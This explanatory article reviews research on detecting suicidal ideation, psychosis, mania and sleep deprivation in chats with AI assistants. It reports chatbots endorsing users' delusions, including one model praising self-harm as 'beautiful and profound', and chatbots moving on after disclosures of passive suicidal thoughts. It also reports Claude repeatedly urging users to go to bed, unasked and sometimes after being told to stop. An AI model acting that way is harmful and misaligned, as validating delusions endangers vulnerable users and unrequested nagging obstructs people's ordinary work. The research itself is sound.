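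Passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish not to wake up, can get too little attention even when a person states them explicitly. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared an AI interviewer with clinicians, using simulated patients. The AI noticed safety concerns more often than the clinicians did, but it was less than half as likely to establish the details. When a patient mentioned passive suicidal thoughts, the AI usually moved on to another topic.

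*Beyond the Flag* points out that a yes-or-no test counts both passive ideation and active planning with access to means as a "yes." A model could therefore score perfectly on the test without being able to tell a user who wishes they were dead from one whom a clinician would treat as an emergency.

### Farewells, jokes, fiction and friends

Some messages are hard to interpret because a suicidal user and a safe one could write the same words. A farewell note may contain only thanks, apologies and practical arrangements. A resignation letter that thanks everyone and explains who should have the office plants is ordinary, unless the user has written similar letters to their family. In role-play, a goodbye can also be mistaken for part of the story. Li and colleagues cite the last chat between a suicidal teenager and a role-play bot, in which the bot missed a farewell.

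Dark humour causes both false alarms and missed cases. Bloom and colleagues had staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list flagged in one group of teenagers. Just over half were actually about suicide. Of these, about 20% were jokes or hyperbole, and only 14.5% expressed active, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour that were the writer's own and seemed sincere, which suggests that roughly one in thirteen of all flagged entries did so. Teenagers write "kms" ("kill myself") about homework and also when they mean it, and a person who jokes about suicide may be suicidal too. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a detector that uses a language model to judge whether the wording is metaphorical or exaggerated. This check is sensible, but the model often has only a few words to go on.

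A fictional character can express suicidal thoughts as explicitly as a real person. A user who writes such a character may be working on a novel, or may find it easier to give their own thoughts to a character. A question about a suicidal friend is also ambiguous. Taking it at face value is usually right, and treating the user as the person at risk could stop them from getting useful advice, but some people who ask about a friend are asking about themselves.

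The studies with the cleanest labels tend to leave out these cases. Thomas and colleagues excluded anyone who contacted the crisis line about someone else, and Vowels and colleagues used no deliberately ambiguous cases. Their results therefore can't show how well a model handles messages from a novelist or a worried friend.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked for missed cases among users of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Ash can offer crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier reads users' messages and can display a banner with a hotline. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

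The researchers sampled conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A language model acting as a judge checked every conversation four times for suicidal ideation or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
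| Judge's threshold | 1 of 4 readings | 3 of 4 readings |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, missed by the classifier | 276 | 68 |
| Of these, confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, given no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury, not suicide. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged.

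That rate is a lower bound because the psychologists read only the conversations that the judge flagged. Nobody checked the other 19,200. If one in a thousand of those contained a crisis that went without resources, there would be 19 more failures besides the three. This is a real possibility because the judge, the classifier and the chatbot all work from the same words and may all miss the same indirect remark. The stricter threshold in December also sent fewer doubtful cases to the psychologists, so the lack of failures that month is weaker evidence than it looks.

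The rate also looks lower because its denominator, the 800 flagged conversations, includes 264 that the psychologists read and found to contain no risk. Without them, the failure rate is at least 0.56%. Calculated the same way, the classifier alone missed at least 15% of the real cases that the judge flagged.

One conversation shows why a second layer helps. A user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for things such as suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot decoded them and offered crisis resources.

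The audit did not measure false alarms. Its results may not apply to general-purpose assistants, whose users have less reason to expect questions about their mental health and may disclose less.

### Detecting thoughts and predicting attempts

The scores above are based on reference labels that come from risk ratings, forum names or judgements about words. None of these labels records who later attempted suicide, so the scores are evidence about detecting suicidal thoughts, not about predicting attempts.

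Much of the caution about prediction comes from *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of 365 studies from 50 years of research. Known risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that time. However, the studies rarely combined several risk factors, and they followed people for nearly ten years on average. The meta-analysis therefore does not establish whether richer evidence, such as a long conversation, could predict what someone will do within the next few hours.

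Combining factors improves the prediction of suicide, but not enough to make it reliable. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models, most of which had good overall accuracy, at 0.80 or higher. But in most cases, when a model flagged someone as likely to die by suicide, it was right at most 1% of the time, because such deaths are rare even among people at high risk.

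Later work with language models has mostly focused on detection. Thomas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 predicted suicide plans about as well as clinicians did, with a positive predictive value of 60% to their 70% and a sensitivity of 62% to their 53%. Predicting a plan is not the same as predicting an attempt, though. Bloom and colleagues found that teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had about a third higher odds of typing a flagged entry than other teenagers. The difference is real but small, and the comparison is based on the teenagers' history rather than their current risk.

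Timing is another difficulty. Holley and colleagues note that suicidal ideation alone has limited value for predicting attempts, and that it can escalate to an attempt within minutes. Even a correct judgement may therefore soon be out of date, because a user may become suicidal before the conversation ends, or a crisis may pass by the next morning.

Labels such as "high risk" make it easy to confuse the two tasks. On the nursing scale that Thomas and colleagues used, a high score means that a person has many known risk factors. The score does not estimate the probability that the person will die by suicide, even if a model fills in the scale perfectly.

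## Detecting psychosis and mania

Unlike a user thinking of suicide, who may say so, a user with a delusion rarely reports having one, because they believe it is true and want help acting on it. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) make this point about grandiose plans in mania and fears of persecution in paranoia in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. A chatbot therefore has to recognise the belief itself as a possible symptom.

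Detection can rely on form (how the person writes) or content (what they believe). Evidence of form includes sentences that don't follow from each other, answers that drift away from the question, and pressured speech. Evidence of content includes beliefs that strangers are persecuting the person, that they have a special mission or extraordinary powers, or that someone else is putting thoughts into their head (thought insertion).

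Disorganised speech and delusions can each occur without the other. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* quotes a patient who told an interviewer, "I am under tension, I cannot feel joy that you, namely, look stupid." The patient's speech is full of linking words such as "when", "therefore" and "namely", so software that counted them would probably rate it as well connected. Conversely, someone who believes that the neighbours are poisoning them may write an orderly letter about it.

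### Semantic coherence

The usual way to measure form is to compute how close neighbouring stretches of speech are in meaning. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, did it like this:

1. They split each transcript into phrases.
2. They replaced each word with a vector, a list of 300 to 400 numbers that represents its meaning. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.
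3. They averaged the word vectors in each phrase to get a phrase vector, *L*ᵢ for phrase *i*.
4. They computed the cosine of the angle between each phrase vector and the next, (*L*ᵢ · *L*ᵢ₊₁) / (|*L*ᵢ| |*L*ᵢ₊₁|). This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The average of these cosines is the first-order coherence. Comparing each phrase with the next but one gives second-order coherence.

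Suppose the tide-table user says that the tides rose, that the ground shook and that their manager has the keys. If the invented two-number vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9) represent these statements, the cosines between neighbours are 0.97 and 0.45. First-order coherence is 0.71 and second-order coherence is 0.22. The lower cosine, 0.45, marks the point where the user turns from the theory to the resignation letter. People often change the subject like this when they talk to an assistant.

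Bedi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 who had mild psychotic symptoms, then followed them for up to two and a half years. Five developed psychosis. The researchers took three measurements from each interview: the lowest coherence between neighbouring phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the speaker used words such as "that" and "which". They plotted each person as a point, drew the smallest solid that enclosed everyone who stayed well, and predicted psychosis for anyone outside it. All five fell outside, and the researchers reported 100% accuracy, compared with 79% for clinical symptom ratings.

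This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Five cases are very few, and a forecast that nobody would become psychotic would have been right for 85% of the group. The 100% accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the test the researchers describe, which checked each person against a solid drawn without them. Every such solid has at least four corners, and a person at a corner falls outside the solid when it is redrawn without their point. The test should therefore have misclassified at least four people who stayed well. The 100% probably describes how well the solid fitted the people used to draw it.

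Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth*, applied the approach to interviews from a different high-risk group. The review *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* reports their accuracy as 79%. Another review, *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health*, found no two independent studies that used the same protocol, variables or follow-up period, and concluded that the field had no replicable findings on who will develop a disorder.

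### Speech graphs

A speech graph records the order of words, not their meaning. Each different word is a point, and an arrow runs from each word to the next. "I saw the sea and the sea saw me" has nine words, six of them different, so its graph has six points and eight arrows, two of which run from "the" to "sea". The repeated words create loops, so you can follow the arrows from any of the points "saw", "the", "sea" and "and" to any other. These four points are the graph's largest strongly connected component. In "The sea rose and I walked home very slowly", no word repeats, so the graph is a single line and its largest strongly connected component contains only one point.

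Mota, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012), in *Speech Graphs Provide a Quantitative Measure of Thought Disorder in Psychosis*, used a grammatical version of this method, with points for subjects, verbs and objects. They asked 24 people to describe a recent dream: eight with schizophrenia, eight with mania and eight with no diagnosis. Those with mania talked more than those with schizophrenia, returned to the same points more often and digressed into waking events, which the researchers treated as flight of ideas. A classifier separated mania from schizophrenia with sensitivity and specificity of about 94%, or one mistake among the sixteen patients, compared with 62.5% for two standard symptom scales.

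An assistant more often has to distinguish people with mania from healthy people, and the symptom scales did this better than the graphs. The people with mania didn't even use significantly more words than the healthy speakers.

In *Graph analysis of dream reports is especially informative about psychosis*, Mota, Furtado and colleagues (2014) tested 60 people, 20 with schizophrenia, 20 with bipolar disorder and 20 with neither. They compared equal-length stretches of speech so that talkativeness could not explain the results. Graphs of the dream reports distinguished bipolar speakers from healthy ones, but graphs of what people said they had done before the dream did not. Most messages to an assistant are probably more like these accounts of the day than like dream reports.

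### Larger studies in more languages

Studies from 2026 undermine the simplest coherence measures. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) compared 131 computed measures with human ratings of about 6,300 texts in English, Danish and Chinese. Only six tracked the ratings in all three languages, and only weakly. Average similarity between neighbouring words was not among them. With one set of word vectors, this average is 0.160 for "A fox jumped over the tree" and 0.194 for the scrambled "fox tree jumped over the a", so the scrambled version counts as more coherent.

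Human raters did better: they judged people in a first episode of psychosis to be less coherent than healthy speakers, and lower coherence went with more severe delusions. The form of speech therefore contains evidence of psychosis, but the standard formula captures it poorly and may even give the opposite result. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* compared 104 Japanese patients with 101 healthy speakers and found that the patients' words were more similar to each other than the healthy speakers' words were.

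Complicated measures also often fail to outperform simple ones. Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research*, tested 51 measures on German and Russian speech. Few did better than the best of three basic measures (word count, sentence count and average sentence length). In Russian, no measure correlated more strongly with overall symptom severity than word count, at −0.35, and people with worse symptoms tended to say less. In a chat, though, a user may write a short message only because they have a short question. The measures that best distinguished people with psychosis from healthy people were mostly the same ones that best distinguished people with depression from healthy people. The same difficulty appeared with questionnaires, where speech indicated that someone was unwell but not which condition they had.

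The largest study used the sound of patients' voices, which a typed conversation lacks. In *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only*, He, Kirdun and colleagues (2026) combined recordings of 453 patients from ten countries. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had fewer than 50 patients. Their best model's typical error for delusions was about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and accuracy fell as symptoms became more severe. The spread of scores within each site implies that guessing the site's average for every patient would give an error of about 1.3, although the patients in the test may have been harder to score.

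### Posts and searches before a relapse

Comparing a person with their own past avoids some of these problems, because a terse writer is measured against their own terse messages. *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders* describes a model that compares patients' Facebook activity before a hospital admission with their activity in healthier periods, using word choice, sentence complexity and posting times.

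Birnbaum and colleagues tried something similar with Google searches. The review *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* reports that they collected 32,733 searches from 42 people and classified each month as leading up to a relapse or not. The best model had an AUC of 0.71. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5. Before a relapse, people searched less often and used shorter queries.

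The same group has also compared people with different diagnoses. In *Identifying Psychotic Symptoms and Predicting Relapse Through Social Media*, Birnbaum, Rizvi and colleagues (2018) distinguished 62 people with psychotic disorders from 24 healthy people with 80% accuracy, and from 39 people with mood disorders with 70% accuracy. Labelling everyone psychotic would have been right 72% and 61% of the time. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) gathered 3.4 million Facebook messages from 223 people and examined what patients had posted in the 18 months before their first admission.

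Some studies with weaker labels report higher scores. *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders* describes a classifier with an AUC of 0.97 that distinguished posts in a schizophrenia forum from posts in forums about fitness, jokes and parenting. Nobody had confirmed that the schizophrenia forum's users had the disorder. Predicting a relapse from searches is much harder, and 0.71 is a more realistic guide to what everyday text can reveal.

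### Tests with chatbots

Unlike word counts, language models can read the content of what someone writes. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models recognise delusions when asked. The researchers created 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. The users believed that an AI was sentient, were emotionally dependent on one, or believed they had a spiritual mission. A language model played each user in 16-turn conversations in which distress rose to self-harm or thoughts of harm. Each user had a matching version with the same distress but no delusion. The full study covered six chatbots and 4,200 conversations.

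Before replying, four open models had to say whether the user was delusional:

| Model | Non-delusional messages flagged | Delusional messages missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 9% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 21% | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 16% | 0.86 |

Llama-3.1-8B's F1 looks respectable only because delusional messages were so common in the test. The reference label is also uncertain. It records what the researchers told the simulated user to express, and two clinically trained raters who read a sample of messages agreed with it only moderately (0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

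A model that can detect a delusion may not use that ability when it replies. In ordinary replies to delusional users, Qwen3-30B and the two smaller models at least partly endorsed the user's belief 53% to 61% of the time. When asked about distress, the open models recognised it almost as often in delusional users as in the others. Yet OLMo-3-7B offered help in only 8% of its replies at the most dangerous stage, compared with 37% when there was no delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies and offered help more often when the user was delusional. Aquilina and colleagues didn't ask these two models for an explicit judgement, so their detection rates are unknown.

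Another approach is to score language over time. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to give each message a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1. They then had a language model imitate 1,166 Reddit users from forums about subjects such as paranoia and hearing voices, along with a comparison group from forums about subjects such as cooking and physics. The simulated users talked to three chatbots for 34 turns. Scores rose by about 0.02 a turn in the first group and fell slightly in the comparison group.

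The classifier matched its labels well, with an F1 of 0.91, but the labels came from the forums. Some of those forums are about depersonalisation, in which people feel unreal but usually know it is only a feeling, and one is about excessive daydreaming. Two human annotators read 100 of the posts and agreed with the forum label on 80% of them. A rising score may therefore reflect more talk about strange experiences without being evidence that anyone holds a false belief. The score may also rise simply because two language models drift when they talk to each other.

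Researchers also use language models to judge chatbots' replies. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) used published case descriptions to write 16 messages from users with psychosis and collected replies from four models. Two people and three judge models answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the delusion. On the same scale from chance to perfect, agreement with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Gemini agreed perfectly with the consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote's agreement was only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion. Every message came from a case of psychosis, so the study can't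 show whether a model would wrongly detect psychosis in a healthy user.

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested triage, the more practical judgement of how soon someone needs care. They wrote 112 cases covering psychosis, mood disorders, suicidality and other conditions, at four levels of urgency from routine to emergency. Each of 15 chatbots read one message per case.

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), recommending care within one or two days instead of immediately. In these cases they often recognised a severe decline but gave weight to the absence of suicidal intent or violence. This matters for psychosis, which can endanger people by leaving them unable to look after themselves. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers.

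Of the 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate urgency the most. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, rating only 20% correctly, which is worse than random guessing. But they mostly ranked the cases in the right order. Their main fault was setting the thresholds between urgency levels too low, which is easier to correct than an inability to tell mild cases from severe ones. Clinicians also found these thresholds difficult, and pairs of them agreed on a case only 63% of the time.

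These messages contained every fact needed for the decision, usually in more than 500 words. Weilnhammer and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot would notice that a fact was missing and ask for it.

### Mania

A detector for delusions will miss many people with mania, since by the estimate given earlier about half of people with bipolar disorder never have psychosis. Their mood, energy and behaviour change instead, and a chat shows this only indirectly. Long messages, sudden changes of subject and frequent new plans may be the typed equivalent of a manic person's talk. Pressured speech has no close equivalent in text, although a keyboard app could record typing speed and pauses. Reports of lost sleep can help, but lost sleep has many other explanations.

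The speech-graph studies offer some evidence from spoken language, but only the first examined people who were manic at the time, and there were eight of them. The second sorted people by diagnosis, as social media research often does. According to the review of youth mental health, nobody has yet shown that speech can predict the onset of bipolar disorder.

Chatbot studies add little evidence on detecting mania. The triage cases group it with psychotic depression. Shimgekar and colleagues found that grandiose language increased over their simulated conversations, but a user can sound grandiose without any change in energy or need for sleep. Reese and colleagues mention two earlier studies that used prompts from manic users, but both scored the model's replies, not whether it had recognised mania. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania doesn't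 separate the two.

None of these studies compares an assistant's judgement that a real user is manic with a clinician's assessment of that user at about the same time. They therefore don't measure the sensitivity or specificity of detecting mania in assistant conversations. A useful study would follow people with bipolar disorder who agreed to share their chats, assess their mood every week, and include healthy users who were busy or excited.

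### Hard cases

Reese and colleagues cite the DSM-5, which defines a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. A belief is therefore not a delusion just because it is strange or false. A single message rarely shows how firmly someone holds a belief or whether it is new for them.

A founder might write at two in the morning that their company will transform medicine and that they have just put their savings into it. Start-ups encourage this kind of talk, so the most useful evidence would be the founder's usual behaviour. Someone who has talked this way for years, and has a business partner and a budget, is less worrying than someone who had no interest in medicine until last week, though having a real company doesn't rule out mania. It would also help to know whether the founder can rest when they have the chance and whether bad news changes the plan. A colleague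 could answer both questions better than the founder.

A detector that relies on vocabulary can mistake religious experience for psychosis. In one of Aquilina and colleagues' conversations without a delusion, a woman wanted to try burning sage and lavender oil for her sick mother instead of using the hospital's medicine, and felt that the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit. Llama-3.1-8B labeled this a spiritual delusion. Her choice might be bad for her mother, but it was part of a family argument about treatment. To distinguish faith from illness, a clinician would want to know whether others in her religious community share the belief, whether it developed gradually or within days, and whether she is still managing her ordinary life. Members of her community would probably notice if her faith had become strange.

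Some risks, such as self-harm, are clear whether or not the user is deluded. Another simulated user, a young man who had stopped going to the mosque, hit his head until it throbbed and compared this to the discipline of the prophets. OLMo-3-7B called it "beautiful and profound". In the matching conversation without the spiritual language, the same model urged him to call someone.

A novelist writing in character may describe thought insertion accurately. The DelusionScore can rise in such a conversation, because one of the themes Shimgekar and colleagues tracked consisted of words such as "scene", "story" and "character", and its score rose along with the others. A model can also mistake delusions for fiction. When one of Reese and colleagues' simulated patients described enemies who looked like green shadows, Llama replied as if to a fantasy story and suggested building a protective barrier.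 Earlier drafts, or questions about plot and pacing, would suggest that the user is writing fiction. If the character has the user's own job, street and recent breakup, the assistant has reason to ask whether the user is describing their own experiences.

Stalking is harder to assess because the relevant facts lie outside the conversation. A person whose former partner really is following them may sound frightened and suspicious, and see connections between small events. Threatening messages, camera footage, a police report or a friend who has seen the same car would support the account. Illness becomes more likely if the person describes ever more pursuers, takes strangers' coughs as signals, or believes the stalker can read thoughts. "He always knows where I am" doesn't suggest illness in the same way, since a hidden tracker would explain it. A person can also have both a stalker and a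 psychotic illness, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other. Aquilina and colleagues left out delusions of persecution, so their detection rates don't apply here.

The tide-table user's theory may be easier to check than their health. The user could write down the date, place and size of the next few earthquakes in advance, and someone else could check whether the predictions did better than chance. Small earthquakes happen every day, so a vague prediction could easily come true by chance. An assistant could also ask what result would make the user give up the theory. A person with a delusion may explain away every failure, but so do many healthy people who have spent years on an idea. Even a successful prediction would not show whether the user is manic, which depends on their sleep, energy and usual behaviour.

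## Detecting sleep deprivation

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of people had reported this on Reddit over several months. Some of Claude's replies said "get some rest", and one read, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Some users found the reminders thoughtful, while others found them annoying, especially as Claude often had the time wrong. One user wrote that at about 8:30 in the morning, Claude would often tell them to go to bed and suggest picking the work up again "in the morning".

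According to PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026), Claude had been urging users to sleep since at least March, in models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Telling Claude to stop worked for some users but not for others.

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. That describes the behaviour without explaining it, and the other explanations in circulation were guesses:

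- Some users thought it was a deliberate wellbeing feature, or a way to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely, partly because Claude doesn't receive information about how much someone uses it. But Anthropic could have trained Claude to encourage rest without that information.
- Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating a phrase that its training data contains in similar situations.
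- Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested hidden instructions in the system prompt. He also thought that Claude might start to wrap up when a conversation nearly fills the amount of text it can process.

Some of these guesses are testable. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that prompt updates for its website and apps don't apply to developers who use Claude through the API. If those prompts caused the reminders, those developers shouldn't see them. If full conversations caused them, the reminders should cluster near the end of very long chats at any hour. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the published prompt for one affected model, doesn't mention sleep, but that version dates from November, months after the complaints. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic also doesn't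 publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding tool.

### Guessing without a clock

Claude's system prompt supplies the current date at the start of each conversation, but the date doesn't show the time of day or when the user last slept, so Claude has to infer these from the text. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) suggests that a model might estimate how much time has passed from the amount of text or from time markers in it. But the amount of text is a poor guide, since the same messages could have been written in one night or over a month.

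An assistant can seem perceptive when it guesses that a user is short of sleep, because so many people are. If it told randomly chosen users to go to bed, roughly a third might feel that it had noticed something about them, so their reports would not be evidence that it had detected sleep deprivation.

Timestamps would help, but a model also has to use them. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on conversations in which a safety rule depended on the time. In one, a user had to stop drinking at 9:30, two hours before having a tooth out under sedation. At 10:05 the user asked whether to take big gulps or steady sips of water, and Kimi K3 recommended steady sips. On average, the models were right 92% of the time when asked directly how much time had passed, but they caught only 30.5% of the violations. Detection rates ranged from 0.1% for GPT-4o mini to 84.9% for Claude Opus 5. An assistant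 could therefore have evidence that someone has been typing for twenty hours and still fail to use it when giving advice.

When the researchers removed the timestamps, the models also rarely asked how much time had passed, doing so in only 3.7% of replies. Models may do better when they can check a clock. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), models with a clock tool and no date in the prompt checked the clock in 157 of 168 responses. In that study, users returned to a conversation after a break, and the models had to work out whether a planned event was still to come. Models can tell that from a clock, but not how long the user has been awake.

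Models also interpret delays differently than people do. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an assistant should look something up again after a gap in the conversation, then compared models' decisions with those answers. Without timestamps, the models did about as well as random guessing (50%). With timestamps, none scored above 65%.

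### What lost sleep does to speech and typing

Even if it knew the exact time, an assistant would need some sign of sleep loss in the messages themselves. The experiments suggest that one bad night has very little effect on what people say.

Holding, Sundelin and colleagues (2019), in *Sleep deprivation and its effects on communication during individual and collaborative tasks*, randomly assigned 183 healthy adults to a night without sleep or a normal night. The next day, participants had three minutes to say words beginning with F, A or S. The sleepless group averaged 41 words and the rested group 38, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also spoke for similar lengths of time and at a similar volume. Some earlier studies had found that sleep loss made people less fluent, but those had 9 to 24 participants.

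The participants then worked in pairs. One described a model made of nine toy bricks, and the other, who couldn't see it, tried to build a copy. When the builder had not slept, the pair placed about 1.2 fewer bricks correctly. When the describer had not slept, the pair placed about 0.9 more correctly, an unexpected result that was only just distinguishable from chance. Lost sleep therefore seems to have made people worse at following instructions but not at giving them. This makes tiredness hard for an assistant to detect, because it mostly has access to what its users write and might notice the effect only when they misread its instructions.

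Typing speed changes more reliably, but the change is small. In *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing*, Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues (2017) studied 31,793 people who had agreed to link their Bing searches with data from a Microsoft wristband. The data covered about 3 million nights and 75 million keystrokes and clicks. Bing sent each keystroke to its servers to suggest search completions, so the researchers could measure the time between keystrokes, which averaged 225 milliseconds.

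They modelled this time as a sum:

keystroke time = constant + effect of the key + effect of the time of day + effect of hours since waking + effect of time in bed + error

They fitted all the effects at once, which let them separate a late hour from a long day. Between the best and worst values of each factor, keystroke time varied by:

| Factor | Difference | Share of average keystroke time |
|---|---|---|
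| Time of day | 40 ms | 18% |
| Hours since waking | 42 ms | 19% |
| Time in bed the night before | 12 ms | 5% |

After two nights in a row with less than six hours in bed, people typed 4.8% more slowly, or about 11 milliseconds per keystroke, than after two longer nights. Time of day affects typing speed more than this, so a detector that didn't account for it would mostly pick up that effect. It might flag a well-rested person at four in the morning and miss a tired one at eleven.

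People took six days to get back to normal after two short nights, but they also had more short nights during the following week, so the six days don't measure recovery from the first two alone. The sample was 94% male and excluded searches on phones. It also excluded any night with less than four hours in bed, so it can't show how someone types after the three days the tide-table user claims to have been awake.

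An assistant usually has less data than the search engine did, because it receives the finished message without the timing of each keystroke or the letters the user deleted. It can still see spelling mistakes, which Althoff and colleagues also tried as a measure, along with use of the backspace key. The results were similar to those for typing speed but noisier, because mistakes are less frequent than keystrokes.

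Spoken conversations contain more evidence. Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, recorded 22 healthy women reading *The Count of Monte Cristo* aloud in French, first after a normal night and then after two nights of at most three hours' sleep. They cut the recordings into 15-second pieces and trained classifiers to label each one as recorded before or after the short nights.

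| Training and test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One classifier for everyone, tested on a speaker it had never heard | 0.56 |
| One classifier for everyone, tested on speakers it had heard | 0.77 |
| A separate classifier for each speaker | 0.86 |

The shared classifier did little better than guessing on people it had not been trained on, partly because sleep loss made some women speak more flatly and others more animatedly. The personal classifiers needed recordings of the same woman both rested and short of sleep, and an assistant is unlikely to have such recordings with reliable labels. These classifiers could also distinguish two sessions recorded in the same condition, though less well, so their score of 0.86 may partly reflect ordinary differences between sessions.

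Longer sleep deprivation is easier to detect. In *Predicting Fatigue and Psychophysiological Test Performance from Speech for Safety-Critical Environments*, aviation professionals read aloud at intervals over 60 hours without sleep. A model estimated from their voices how long they had been awake, with an average error of about ten hours. That might distinguish someone on their third day awake from someone who got up that morning, but not a late night from an ordinary evening. Time of day can also complicate voice analysis. The review *Voice Stress Analysis* found two studies of sleep deprivation, and voices varied with the time of day in both. In one, the pitch of twelve bomber crew members' voices fell in the early hours of the morning during 36-hour simulated missions.

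These experiments measured speech, keystrokes or clicks. They did not test whether anyone can recognise sleep loss from the text of messages to an assistant. Social media posts about insomnia do provide text, but a detector trained on them may learn only to recognise people who say they can't sleep.

### Comparing the evidence in a chat

| Evidence | What it may show | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
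| The user reports how long they slept | Hours of sleep | Exaggeration, fiction, poor memory |
| A message sent at 4 a.m. | The user is awake at 4 a.m. | Shift work, another time zone |
| No long gap between messages for two days | No long sleep in that time | A shared account, automated messages |
| A very long session | Very little without the gaps | A chat left open for days |
| More errors than this user normally makes | Something has changed | Alcohol, medication, haste, a new phone |

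The user's own statement is usually the best evidence, because it is the only item in the table that is directly about sleep, but it can still be wrong. How long a user slept is also a separate question from how sleepy they feel. All the women in the voice study had the same short nights, but their ratings of how sleepy they felt varied widely. An assistant that needs to know both should ask about both.

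Timestamps are most useful over a long period. One message at 4 a.m. means little, but if someone has written at least once every two hours since yesterday morning, they can't have slept for longer than two hours at a stretch. A nine-hour gap, however, doesn't prove that the user slept, because they may have lain awake without their phone. Contradicting the tide-table user's claim to have been awake for three days would therefore require other evidence, such as a message saying they had just woken up.

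Judging whether a user is up late from the time of a message requires knowing the user's local time. Noon in Coordinated Universal Time, which many computer systems use, is 4 a.m. in Los Angeles in winter and 9 p.m. in Tokyo. Travel can cause further errors, because a user's device may show local time while their body is still on home time.

Shift work can cause a detector to raise false alarms and to miss real cases. A night nurse who writes at 4 a.m. may have slept well all day, so a reminder to go to bed would be useless. But night workers are also more likely to be short of sleep. Thoret and colleagues cite an estimate that more than one worker in five works at night and is badly sleep-deprived. A rule that ignored night messages from known shift workers would spare the rested ones needless reminders but miss many who are tired.

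Writing errors are weak evidence of sleep deprivation without a baseline for the individual user. People who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language may make mistakes even when fully rested. In *Written Language Production in Children With Developmental Language Disorder*, Greek children with developmental language disorder, which is distinct from dyslexia, misspelled 43% of the words they wrote, compared with 21% for other children of the same age. A detector that used the same error threshold for everyone would repeatedly flag such writers.

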